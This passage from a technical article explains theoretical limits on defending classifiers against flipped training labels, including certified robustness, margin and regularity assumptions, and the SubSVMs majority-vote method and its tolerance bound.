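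The $2\eta$ bound from the first section corresponds to a worse case, in which all $2k$ disputed points are copies of one input. The classifier then gets all $2k$ wrong under one of the labellings, instead of $k$.

The limit also applies to certified classifiers. If the certified radius at a disputed point is at least $k$, training on either clean labelling gives the same prediction there, which is wrong for one of the labellings. In the extreme case, a classifier that ignores its training data has an infinite certified radius but, as Rosenfeld and colleagues note, only 50% accuracy with two balanced classes.

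### Assumptions that rule out the rival

A defence can do better only if something excludes one of the two labellings. Laxman, Mittal and Venkatesan (2013), in *Error Correction in Learning using SVMs*, compare this to an error-correcting code, where redundancy in a message lets the receiver repair it. The receiver can correct $k$ errors only if any two valid messages differ in more than $2k$ places, and plausible labellings must similarly differ in many labels.

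Without such an assumption, a learner may do poorly even with plenty of data. Laxman and colleagues cite results showing that learning from adversarially mislabelled data can be NP-hard. In one, finding a linear classifier that beats random guessing is intractable in the worst case, even when some linear classifier fits nearly all the labels.

The guarantees assume that a linear boundary separates the clean data with some margin. A wide margin can exclude other labellings, because a boundary that moved past $2k$ points would have to pass between points too close together to leave that margin. With an RBF kernel, separability alone excludes no labellings, so only the width of the margin can exclude any.

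Their second condition, regularity, requires that an SVM trained on a small random sample of the clean data usually classifies nearly all of it correctly. They prove that every separable dataset is regular for some sample size. Their algorithm, SubSVMs, trains many SVMs on small random samples of the received data, drawing each point from either class with equal probability, and relabels every point by majority vote. A small sample often contains few wrong labels, and the SVMs trained on such samples outvote those trained on samples with many.

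Let $M$ be the margin, $R$ the radius of a ball containing the data, $s_0$ the sample size at which the clean data are regular, and $s$ the size of the samples that SubSVMs draws. The theorem tolerates a share $\varepsilon$ of flipped labels if

$$\varepsilon < 1 - 2\theta - \frac{1}{2(1-\eta-\delta)} - \frac{4cR^2}{M^2}\cdot\frac{(s-s_0)\log^2 s}{s}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the error rate allowed by regularity, $\delta$ is the chance that regularity fails, and $\eta$ now bounds the chance that a sample has fewer than $s_0/2$ clean points from either class. The probability of a wrong label after the vote then falls exponentially with the number of SVMs.

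The last term usually isn't negligible. If it were, the learner could tolerate almost half the labels being wrong. The margin can't exceed the radius, so with $s_0 = 10$ and $s = 20$ the right side is positive only if the constant $c$ is below about 0.03, and the theorem doesn't specify $c$. Drawing smaller samples shrinks the last term but makes it less likely that a sample contains enough clean points. SubSVMs beat ordinary SVMs on a range of benchmark datasets with many wrong labels, but the theorem doesn't give a defender a reliable limit on how many flipped labels the learner can tolerate.

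Levine and Feizi mention older results by Sloan (1995) on when learning remains possible despite flipped labels. If the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution, such results bound the average error with high probability, but they don't guarantee any particular prediction. Like the margin condition, they depend on facts about the clean data that a defender who has only the received labels can't check directly.
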